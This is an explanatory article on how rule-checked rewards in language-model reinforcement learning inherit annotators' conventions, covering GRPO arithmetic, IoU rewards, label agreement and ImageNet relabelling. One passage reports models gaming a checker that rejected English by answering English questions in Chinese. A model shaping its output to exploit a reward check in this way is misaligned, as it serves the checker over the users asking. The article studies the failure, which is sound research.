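# How rule-checked rewards inherit annotator conventions rather than task intent

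## How a rule-checked reward scores an answer

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a much longer phase in which the model learns to predict text. For some years, the score usually came from a second model, called a reward model. People picked the better of two answers, and developers trained the reward model to predict those picks, then used it to grade the language model's output. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

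Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed program. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, in which the model earned 10 points when a program found its answer correct and 0 otherwise. The more usual values are 1 and 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and it now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). The program, called the checker, verifies only that an answer matches a stored reference, such as an answer key, a marked stretch of video, or a suite of tests, so "rule-checked reward" is a more exact name than "verifiable reward".

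### One training step

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-checked rewards after the text-prediction phase. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all, with enough randomness that the answers differed. It had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another, so that a program could find the answer. The checker compared the final answer with the reference and returned 1 or 0. A separate reward of equal weight went to answers that followed the layout. The training procedure then adjusted the model's weights, and the process repeated for a total of 10,400 steps.

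The adjustment follows a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). DeepSeek had introduced it a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still did the scoring; the arithmetic is the same. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better an answer did than the other answers to the same question:

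Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers in the group, rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 27 + 48?", the reference is "75", and the model writes four answers: 75, 65, 75 and 74. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens in the right answers more probable and tokens in the wrong answers less probable. To keep the change small, training limits how far one update can move any probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

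If the third answer were instead written "seventy-five", a checker that compares strings of characters would mark it wrong. The rewards would become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The answer "75" would get +1.73, and the other three would get −0.58 each. The update would therefore penalize a correct sum written in words as much as it penalizes 65. The formula doesn't use the question or the rules of arithmetic, so the checker's 1s and 0s are the only information about correctness that training receives on this prompt.

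Under this formula, if every answer in a group earns the same reward, each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is why people who build training tasks want some successes but not too many. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, and several asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The formula also gives rare successes more weight. In a group of sixteen, a successful answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one to earn the reward, and 1 if half of them do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases that come from dividing by the standard deviation, and some later variants of GRPO drop the division.

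None of this arithmetic checks whether the reward is sound. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledged from the start that training methods of this family "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and that nobody can guarantee the signal is always reliable.

### Three kinds of check

The simplest check is in mathematics, where a program compares the model's answer with an answer key. The mathematics dataset used to train *DeepSeek-R1* has 26,000 exam and competition questions, each with a reference answer that may be a number, an expression or an equation. An answer that matches the reference earns a reward of 1. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check with a program.

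*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the clearest example of how such a key is made. The developers gathered about 20,000 problems from olympiad yearbooks, training material for the International Mathematical Olympiad, other competition books and online puzzle sites. They used a model to locate the problems in the books, then converted problems and answers into English and a single typesetting notation. They removed proofs and every question whose answer could not be put into a stable format, which left 4,325 problems. The people who first wrote the answers were writing for students and puzzle solvers, who can see that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, not for a string comparison. The reference answer is now whichever form the conversion produced.

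For video and images, the usual check measures overlap. The model gives the start and end times of a described event, or the corners of a box around a named object. The checker compares this answer with a reference interval or box by computing intersection over union (IoU), which is the length or area the two share divided by the total they cover. Say the reference runs from second 10 to second 18, and the model answers 12 to 15. The two intervals share 3 seconds and together cover 8, so the IoU is 3/8, or 0.375. An answer of 11 to 17 would score 6/8, or 0.75.

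Many systems use the IoU itself as the reward, as *DeepVideo-R1* (2025) does for video segments. When a task asks for both time and space, *DELTAVID* (2026) multiplies the two IoUs, so overlaps of 0.7 in each give a reward of 0.49. For test scores, researchers usually set a threshold instead. R@0.5 is the share of questions on which the predicted interval reaches an IoU of at least 0.5, so the answer of 12 to 15 counts as a miss. *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and a stricter one at 0.7.

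The references for Charades-STA, a much-used set of video questions, come from the work of two groups of people. In *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write short household scenes, film them at home and describe one another's films. Other workers then received a video and a list of the action classes known to occur in it, drawn from 157 classes such as "pouring into cup", and marked when each action started and ended. This produced 66,500 intervals averaging 12.8 seconds.

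A year later, *TALL* (2017) added sentences with times attached, which the collection lacked. It split the workers' descriptions into short sentences, matched keywords in each sentence to the names of the action classes, and gave the sentence the interval already recorded for the matching class. Two co-authors checked that each sentence made sense and fitted the activity. The worker who chose the interval was therefore marking an action class, and the model's prompt contains a sentence that someone else wrote. The resulting dataset, Charades-STA, is still in use. *Beyond Scalar IoU* (2026) reports results on it and treats plain IoU as the baseline reward that a new one must outperform.

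With code, the checker runs the program. *DeepSeek-R1* used 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug-fixing problems. DeepSeek drew the bug-fixing problems from real GitHub issues. For each one, the model gets a description of the bug, the faulty code and a set of unit tests (small programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one), at least one of which fails. It has to make all of them pass. Tests of this sort typically come from a project's own developers, who wrote them to check their own fix.

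Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish the tests for their competition problems, so for more than 7,600 of these problems DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used contestants' correct submissions to find test cases with wrong expected outputs, and from the rest it kept those that caught flaws in incorrect submissions. A model therefore wrote the tests, but DeepSeek chose which to keep using submissions from human contestants, who were only trying to solve the problems.

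### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false negative is an answer that fulfills the task but that the checker rejects, like "seventy-five" above. A false positive is an answer that fails the task but that the checker accepts, such as a program that passes every test but breaks on an untested input. If a lucky guess counts as a failure, multiple-choice questions also produce false positives, since a blind guess among four options earns the full reward one time in four.

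Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a score is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the designer intended to reward. A right answer reached through a mistake is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning, but a success if the designer wanted only the right answer. In the video example, suppose the query is "a person opens the refrigerator" and the door moves from second 12 to second 15. A model that answers 12 to 15 has found the opening of the refrigerator, but with a threshold of 0.5 it gets no reward. That is a false negative only if we decide that the task asked for the movement of the door without the walk across the kitchen.

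Such failures can start in the comparison program or in the reference, a distinction Zhu and Kang (2026) draw in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A weak program may treat two equal expressions as different, which they think better engineering can often fix. A reference may be incomplete, as when a problem has several valid answers and the reference lists only one. It may also be wrong. If it gives 57 for 27 + 48, the checker rejects the correct answer, 75, and accepts 57. Zhu and Kang think faults in the annotations are harder to fix because there are so many annotations. A better comparison program would not help with the refrigerator either, because the IoU there is already computed correctly.

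### Where the references come from

Papers often present RLVR as a way to avoid human labels. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) states that the method "eliminates the reliance on human annotation" found in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, states that it removes both the subjectivity and the data-collection cost of RLHF. Gupta and Joshi, who are otherwise critical of checkers, also list the absence of human annotation as an advantage.

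This is partly true, since nobody has to read 512 answers at every step or write out example reasoning for the system to copy. The phrase "minimal reliance on human labeling efforts" in *DeepSeek-R1* refers to not needing that written reasoning. Some references also depend little on human judgement. DeepSeek's logic set includes program-generated puzzles, and half of the roughly 30,000 prompts in *Tulu 3* had no answer key, only a constraint on the form of the reply and a function that tests for it.

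For the rest, people did the labelling earlier, when they wrote the solution in the yearbook, marked the seconds in the video or committed the test to the project. This labelling is not always free. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a newly commissioned task, meaning a prompt together with its grader, usually costs $200 to $2,000. The company Mechanize estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing on each task. Zhu and Kang call gathering checkable annotations "labor-intensive". *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for choosing training questions, includes annotation in its budget and even selects which questions should get an annotated answer.

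The claim about subjectivity is weaker than the one about cost. The comparison is deterministic, so it gives the same answer the same score every time, but it also repeats whatever choice went into the reference. A fairly small number of sources supply a great many references. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million RLVR training items, mostly mathematics, to where they were first collected or made, such as a book, a website, a competition or a crowdsourcing project. Twenty sources accounted for more than 99.7 per cent of the items, and most of the datasets were filtered, reworded or recombined versions of earlier ones. Huang and colleagues later treat all items from one source as a single unit, reasoning that a shared origin and a shared way of annotating tend to give items a similar style. If that is right, a habit of one source's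 annotators can reach many training sets whose makers never saw the annotators' instructions, if there were any.

A reward of 1 means that the answer matches one a particular person gave at a particular time, usually for another purpose. Often the task allows only that answer, so matching it is the same as being correct. When the task allows several answers, the reward still depends on matching the one that person gave.

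## Intent, convention, error and ambiguity in a reference answer

For the earlier prompt "What is 27 + 48?", let A be the set of answers that would satisfy the person asking. A includes 75, "seventy-five" and 75.0. Let V be the set of answers that the checker accepts. If the checker compares strings against the reference "75", V contains only that string.

The intent of the task is the set A of acceptable answers. A labelling error is a reference outside A, such as 57. A prompt is ambiguous if it does not fix A, so that two careful readers could disagree about what belongs in it. Annotators follow a convention when they regularly pick the same kind of answer from A though no prompt asks for it, such as writing every answer in digits. A convention shows only across many items, since a single "75" could be habit or accident.

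A prompt can have many right answers without being ambiguous. If everyone agrees that 75 and 75.0 are both correct, A is settled and has several members. "Name a large city in Canada" is ambiguous because readers may differ on whether Halifax is large. Annotators can form conventions in both situations.

A convention produces false negatives when it leaves part of A outside V, as it does here with "seventy-five" and 75.0. Gupta and Joshi measure the false-negative rate as the probability that the checker returns 0 when the intended reward is 1. That rate depends on what the model writes as well as on the checker, so late in training it is a poor guide to how much of A is in V. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a checker that they had altered to reject every correct answer in English. The false-negative rate began near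 1 and soon fell, even though the checker still rejected English, because the models learned to write answers that a language detector did not class as English. A low rate can therefore mean either that V covers A or that the model has stopped producing the answers that V leaves out.

### Label variation and annotation guidelines

The idea that several labels can be right comes from research on language data. Dataset makers in that field usually collect labels from several people and keep the majority's choice, assuming that the other labels are noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much of this variation is signal. Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, which arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or several options are correct. Differences caused by something like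 a lapse of attention are errors. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all be right, and asks dataset makers to release every annotator's labels.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) stress in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that both kinds of difference can occur in the same dataset. They also separate subjectivity from ambiguity. On a subjective question, annotators may disagree with each other even though each gives the same answer every time, while an ambiguous item tends to make even a single annotator waver. A personal convention looks like the subjective case, since the annotator follows it consistently and another equally careful annotator would have consistently followed a different one.

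The instructions partly determine whether such habits reach the labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators use their own judgement, so the labels are a survey of what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view set out in the dataset makers' guidelines. Röttger and colleagues prefer neither in general, but they want dataset makers to choose one, because each suits a different use.

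They also ran an experiment in which 60 people marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty people answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another 20 used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The remaining 20 made the same decision with only a short definition. Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal views, 0.78 in the group with guidelines, and 0.15 in the group with the short definition. In this experiment, asking annotators to apply a single standard increased agreement only when they had detailed guidelines.

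Many references in RLVR have the weakness of that last group. The checker treats each reference as the standard, as if the data were prescriptive, but the people who wrote the yearbook answers or marked the Charades intervals had no guidelines for the prompt that the model now receives. Röttger and colleagues call such data "an undesirable middle ground". Good guidelines would only reduce the problem, because annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. Annotators also seldom record which guideline they applied to which item, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), so it is hard to tell whether a label followed a rule or a habit.

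### A test for conventions

Because conventions, unlike scattered errors, are predictable, a practical test can help distinguish the two. It requires the references and a second set of labels for the same items from people who saw only the prompt. Researchers can compare the two sets on a few items and look for a short rule that turns the new labels into the references, such as "start two seconds earlier" or "put the fraction in lowest terms". They can then apply the rule to items not used to choose it. If agreement rises sharply, much of the difference was a convention. If the difference instead comes from careless mistakes on a tenth of the items, no short rule will identify that tenth, and agreement will barely change.

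Xu and colleagues did something similar for video. They used 20 labelled queries to choose a margin of two seconds per side, then added it to new intervals marked by people. This raised the share matching the Charades-STA references, at an IoU of 0.5, from 44.0 to 73.7 per cent.

The rule can be more elaborate. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) uses a trained model to convert labels between image datasets that draw boxes and define object classes differently. *AutoVerifier* (2026) deals with human judgements of whether an answer matches a reference, which can rest on unspoken assumptions about what counts as equivalent. It records a checker's recurring mistakes as written "rule cards" and adopts a card only after a validation step. But a longer rule is weaker evidence for a convention, and the test has to use new items, because a large enough model could memorize each annotator's slips one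 by one.

A regular mistake would also pass the test. If an annotator always confused left with right, a one-line rule would repair every label, but the original labels would still be errors. The test shows only that a difference is regular, so a person has to judge whether the references lie inside A. Plank lists separating errors from signal as one of the field's open challenges. Gruber and colleagues describe researchers' attempts to do this as circular, because researchers take variation as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is plausible.

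### Five hard cases

In the refrigerator example, where the door moves from second 12 to second 15, suppose the annotator had marked 10 to 15, with two seconds of lead-in. A model that marks only the door's movement has an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6, which passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. If the IoU is itself the reward, the model gets 0.6, while an answer that includes the lead-in gets 1. The penalty is larger for shorter events. For an event of L seconds the IoU is L/(L + 2), which is 0.33 for one second and 0.83 for ten. The prompt also leaves it slightly ambiguous whether reaching for the handle is part of opening the door. An annotator who habitually includes a lead-in is following a convention that resolves this ambiguity the same way on every item.

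The fractions 12/36 and 1/3 are equal, but a checker may reject the first when the key has the second. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, takes this example from earlier work by Cai and colleagues. If the prompt asks for a fraction in lowest terms, 12/36 is outside A and the rejection is right. If it asks only for a probability, 12/36 is inside A, and the preference for lowest terms is a convention of the key. Xin audited four checkers and separated defects from "specification ambiguity", such as whether a checker should accept an answer with units attached. The audit counts a rejected unreduced fraction as a defect, but Xin elsewhere lists unreduced fractions among "mathematical non-equivalences", so the boundary of A can easily shift even within one careful paper. A checker need not enforce the key's convention. One configuration of the open-source checker math-verify accepted all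 2,062 unreduced fractions in the audit, so for those answers V was as wide as A.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a bug-fixing task whose tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions. The developers' own fix satisfies the intent, so the reference is not an error, but nearly all other valid fixes fall outside V. The required name is mostly not a convention, though it looks like one. A project's habit of starting function names with "get" might be a convention, but the rest of the name was a single choice that no rule learned from other tasks would supply.

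Suppose a model must write a database query to answer "Which customers spent more than $1,000?" The reference query returns names, and the model's query returns names and totals. A person reading the result will probably be content with either, but a program that expects a single column may break on the extra one. Whether the totals are acceptable therefore depends on who or what will use the result, and the prompt is ambiguous until somebody specifies that. If the dataset's annotators always returned the fewest columns that answered the question, a checker that compares whole result tables enforces their convention. If they sometimes added the totals and sometimes didn't, for no visible reason, the checker enforces whichever choice they happened to make for that question.

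Finally, suppose a law firm trains a model on documents by its own staff, who always write dates as "3 March 2026". No prompt mentions this format, but the firm would send back a draft that used any other. Because A is the set of answers that satisfy the person asking, it includes only answers in the firm's format. The habit is regular and unstated, but enforcing it rejects no answer the firm would accept. If the developer then sold the model to a firm that accepted any date format, but checked it against the first firm's documents, the check would reject answers that the second firm would accept.

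### The argument for inheritance

Inheritance occurs when the reward moves a model towards a convention of its references. The case for worrying about it rests on five premises:

1. References carry regularities that no prompt states.
2. The checker gives a higher reward to answers that fit them.
3. The model sometimes produces fitting answers, so training can reinforce them.
4. The regularity is predictable from the input.
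5. The resulting behaviour departs from what users want.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that the model will change, and premise 5 makes the change a fault.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that annotators have stable habits. It studied four people who had each labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained their choices. Once the influence of the sentences themselves had been reduced, a classifier could tell which of the four had produced a single label and explanation 57.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Given the average of 50 annotations by one person, it was right 96.4 per cent of the time. An explanation leaves more room for style than a number or an interval, so these figures probably overstate how recognizable an annotator is from a reference answer alone.

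The best objection to premise 1, that personal habits cancel out when many people contribute, holds only when opposite habits are equally common. If half the annotators add the refrigerator's two-second lead-in and half do not, a model earns an average IoU of 0.8 whether it starts at second 10 or second 12, so the reward favours neither. If two thirds add the lead-in, starting at second 10 earns 0.87 on average and starting with the door at second 12 earns 0.73. Pooling also does not cancel habits that come from the procedure, as when every Charades worker marked action classes instead of sentences.

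Premise 2 fails whenever the checker recognizes all of A, as math-verify did with unreduced fractions. Better programs can do this for notation, but not for the edges of the refrigerator clip. Replacing the program with a language model does not guarantee a wider V. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical proofs, gives the example of a verifier that rejects a valid proof for building a standard family of sets from closed intervals, which include their endpoints, rather than from open intervals, which exclude them.

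The main difficulty for premise 3 is that a model cannot learn from a reward it never receives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to wrong labels. It calls a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it, because training will then reinforce it, and "inactive" if the model cannot. In practice, a chance barely above zero is not enough. If the model writes the rewarded answer with probability p, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 15 per cent when p is 0.01 and 97 per cent when p is 0.2. For the hidden function name, p is probably near the bottom of this range. For most conventions it should be much higher, because an answer that fits a convention is also correct, and a competent model already produces some of those answers.

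A model can learn a constant habit, such as always reducing fractions, without knowing whose habit it is, so the absence of annotators' names from prompts is no objection to premise 4 in such cases. Where habits vary, the text may indicate who the annotator is. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT on three datasets in which crowd workers had written the questions or sentences. It could often recognize the most productive workers from their text alone. On OpenBookQA, a science dataset, naming the worker in the input raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent, and testing on workers absent from training lowered it by up to 23 points. The cues were unusually strong because the workers wrote the inputs as well as choosing the answers, and the experiments used ordinary supervised training rather than rule-checked rewards.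 Where habits vary and the text gives no cue, the model cannot tell which habit to follow, and the differences act as noise.

The most serious objection to premise 5 is that a convention may be part of the task. People who ask for a probability usually want 1/3 and would find 12/36 odd. A developer who reports a bug wants a fix that resembles the rest of the project. Röttger and colleagues point out that a social media company needs its moderation model to apply one specific policy, even where other policies would be valid. On this view, many answers that seem to belong to A do not, and a model trained on the references learns requirements that nobody thought to write down. The boundary between convention and task also affects published error rates. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, are invalid, and that the figure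 could be nearer 5 per cent if reviewers relied more on conventions known to experts on each project.

Inheriting a convention may also be harmless. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers containing a common typesetting mark, the models stopped using the mark, learned more slowly and ended with about the same accuracy. A user who only wants the answer loses nothing. When the checker instead rejected English, one model learned to answer English questions in Chinese. Its accuracy improved, but few of the people asking would have wanted answers in Chinese.

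These arguments show that some conventions belong to the task, but a reference writer's habits serve users only where the writer and the users have the same purpose. If two image datasets use different rules for drawing boxes around the same kind of object, a user who cares where the edges fall cannot be satisfied with both. Evidence from software both supports and limits the objection. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests, although the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Maintainers evidently want things that the tests do not check, while some of the same tests require a function name that a valid fix does not need. Premise 5 therefore has to be settled one convention at a time, by showing the people who will use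 the model some answers that the checker rejected and asking whether they would reject them too.

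## What annotator agreement and relabelling can show

Testing for a convention means comparing two sets of labels, which requires a measure of how well they agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

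κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two people sort 100 posts into hateful and not hateful. Each calls 50 of them hateful, and they agree on 90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

The same raw agreement means much less when one label is rare. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that may trigger cognitive biases, two annotators checked 50 articles for a "bandwagon effect" and agreed on 45 (90 per cent). One marked it in only three articles and the other in four, so they would have agreed 87 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa was 0.23.

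A low kappa does not show why annotators disagree. For "negativity bias", kappa was 0.47, and one annotator had marked 24 articles while the other had marked 11. *BAIT* attributes this to different thresholds rather than scattered judgements, and a personal convention would produce the same pattern.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It has the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

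Two people almost never draw the same box, so the usual measure of agreement for boxes and intervals is IoU. *Rapid Object Annotation* (Denil, 2024) cites 0.88 as roughly the highest average IoU to expect between annotators on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs. If the reward is the IoU itself, a careful person would therefore score about 0.88 against another careful person's box.

All these measures assume that the annotators worked independently. Reviewers for *Event-STVG* (2026), a video dataset, set the boundaries of soccer events with the original interval on screen. The new intervals had a mean IoU of 0.90 with the originals and a median of 1, so at least half were practically identical. *Event-STVG* rightly describes this as consistency under assisted review.

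### What high agreement leaves open

High agreement shows that annotators apply the same standard, but that standard may not match the intent of the task. A shared guideline is often enough to produce high agreement. For *SPOT* (2025), a corpus of French online conversations, three annotators separately coded ten difficult cases, discussed their differences and rewrote the rules. Labelling under the new rules reached a raw agreement of 0.907 and an alpha of about 0.80. If the annotators had settled some of the difficult cases the other way, agreement could have been just as high, with different labels.

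*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports a case where two groups settled on different standards. It compared an AI judge's ratings with those of two human panels on the same items. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of 1, but the judge agreed strongly with one panel and was uncorrelated with the other. The experiment covers one dataset and does not show which panel was right or why they differed.

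*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) takes two checks beyond agreement from measurement theory. Labels have convergent validity if they correlate with other valid labels of related concepts, and discriminant validity if they don't carry information that they shouldn't. Researchers can test discriminant validity by training a model on the labels and seeing whether it predicts something irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues' classifier, which recognized annotators from their labels and explanations, amounts to such a test.

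Agreement is more informative when researchers compare it within teams, between teams and with the reference:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High within each team, low between teams | Each team has its own convention | Compare the guidelines, and look for a rule that converts one team's labels into the other's |
| Low everywhere | The prompt is ambiguous | Ask the same people again; if they repeat their own answers, personal conventions are more likely |
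| Independent annotators agree with one another but not with the reference | The reference contains a convention or an error | Look for a short rule that predicts the difference on new items |
| High everywhere, including with the reference | The reference meets the intent, or everyone shares a habit | Ask the people who will use the answers |

In the third row, a simple rule, such as the two-second margin that Xu and colleagues found for Charades-STA, suggests a convention, because scattered errors would not fit one. A regular error would also fit a simple rule, so someone still has to judge whether the references are acceptable answers.

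### How contradictory labels limit a score

If annotators contradict one another unpredictably, no model can match them all. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) estimates this limit for detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), given here out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. Researchers average it over the object classes and often over several IoU thresholds.

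For images with two annotators, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one annotator's boxes as a detector's output and scored them against the other's, swapping the roles at random. They repeated this on 1,000 random samples, each containing a tenth of the images. On LVIS, a set of photographs with 1,203 object classes, the 95 per cent interval for the score was 62.64 to 67.52. A leading detector scored 66.8, so it matched the test labels about as well as a second person did.

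With three or more annotators this method no longer works. They instead computed alpha, after pairing the boxes that overlapped most, and converted it to mAP with a straight line fitted to other datasets (on a scale from 0 to 1):

mAP = 0.836α + 0.197

| Dataset | Estimated limit (mAP) | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR: 15,000 chest X-rays, three radiologists each | 44.12–50.05 | 31.4 |
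| TexBiG: 2,257 document pages, about two annotators each | 80.28–83.50 | 49.84 |

Solving the equation for alpha gives about 0.33 for the radiologists and 0.74 for the people who marked the document pages. The equation is only approximate, since it gives an impossible mAP of 1.033 for perfect agreement. On both datasets the best detector was well below the limit, so contradictory labels alone cannot explain its score.

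A model can also exceed this limit by learning the most common convention. In the refrigerator example, if two thirds of annotators add the lead-in, a model that always adds it has an average IoU of 0.87 with all the annotators, while two annotators picked at random average 0.82 with each other. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge this possibility. A score above human agreement may therefore mean that a model has inherited a convention, or that it makes fewer careless mistakes than people do.

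Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also compared the original labels of two image collections, COCO and Open Images, with another group's labels, made under different guidelines. The mean scores were 28.39 and 20.55, against 65.08 for LVIS, where both annotators had the same guidelines. This resembles the first row of the diagnostic table, but the images and classes differed too. The researchers declined to estimate a limit from the relabelled files because the files had so many faults, including incomplete annotations.

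### Did image models learn ImageNet's labelling procedure?

ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image recognition, has the longest record of relabelling. Its 50,000 validation images each have one label from a list of 1,000 classes. The makers searched the web for a class name, then asked crowd workers whether that class was in the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the workers were validating one proposed label rather than choosing among all the labels that might apply. A photograph found by searching for "desktop computer" may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Any of these labels would be correct, but the benchmark counts only the one used in the search.

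In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked whether models had started to fit quirks of the original labels. They used six models to propose additional labels. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it, and had five people judge each proposal for the other 24,889 images. A prediction counted as correct if it matched any accepted label. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

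Beyer and colleagues' most direct test used images with several valid labels, including the original one. For images originally labelled "desktop computer", a program that picked a valid label at random would match the original 29.9 per cent of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of the time, matched it 71.1 per cent of the time, and the much older VGG16 matched it 60.0 per cent of the time. The best models also beat random choice across the 253 classes examined for such overlaps, which shows that they had learned to predict which of several correct labels the dataset contained.

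This supports the fourth premise of the argument for inheritance, that a convention can be predictable from the input. But some of the effect may be harmless. A search for "desktop computer" tends to return pictures in which the computer is prominent, and a person who had to give one label might also choose "desktop computer".

By 2026, researchers could compare models trained on ImageNet's labels with general-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text and depend much less on those labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong and found several classes in 33.3 per cent of images, compared with 11 to 21.6 per cent in earlier relabellings. Under the new labels, the accuracy of three multimodal models rose by 5 to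 6 points, while that of EVA-02, the best model trained on ImageNet's labels, rose by 0.05 points. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern on 625 classes, with models that depended more on the training data gaining less from relabelling.

EVA-02 had less room to improve, since it already scored 91 per cent. A comparison on images whose only valid label differs from the original is more informative. On these, the multimodal model GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 only 36 per cent, although EVA-02 was almost 14 points ahead overall. We would expect this if EVA-02 had learned the dataset's regular errors along with its conventions. However, the annotators could see predictions from other models while they worked, and in a later round of checking these came from multimodal models, so the new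 labels may favour such models' answers.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four object detection datasets, including the street scenes of KITTI, where they drew 60 per cent more boxes than the original labels had. The average precision of YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 under the new ones. Grounding DINO, which detects whatever objects a user names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The relabelled KITTI images all come from the dataset's training set, so if YOLOv8-L was trained on them, memorized labels could explain part of its fall.

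Penquitt and colleagues classify the missing boxes as label errors, but many of the objects are small, and some lie in regions the original annotators had marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a confident class label, the number of missing boxes fell from 22,710 to 961. Leaving out tiny, distant cars is a convention rather than an error unless the task requires labelling every car.

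### Relabellers' own conventions

New labels give a second opinion on the task's intent, but relabellers have habits too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, collected earlier corrections and found that 57.2 per cent of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one study. Only 33 per cent of all validation images had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. They attribute the disagreement to differences in method and in how the researchers interpreted the classes.

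*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues with the one by Volkov and colleagues. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86 per cent of images. Chance alone would produce about 77 per cent agreement, because the original label is wrong in only 15.7 per cent of cases according to one relabelling and 11.1 per cent according to the other. Kappa is therefore only about 0.4. The same figures imply that the original label is wrong according to both relabellings on just 6 per cent of images, so any error rate taken from a single relabelling depends heavily on who did it.

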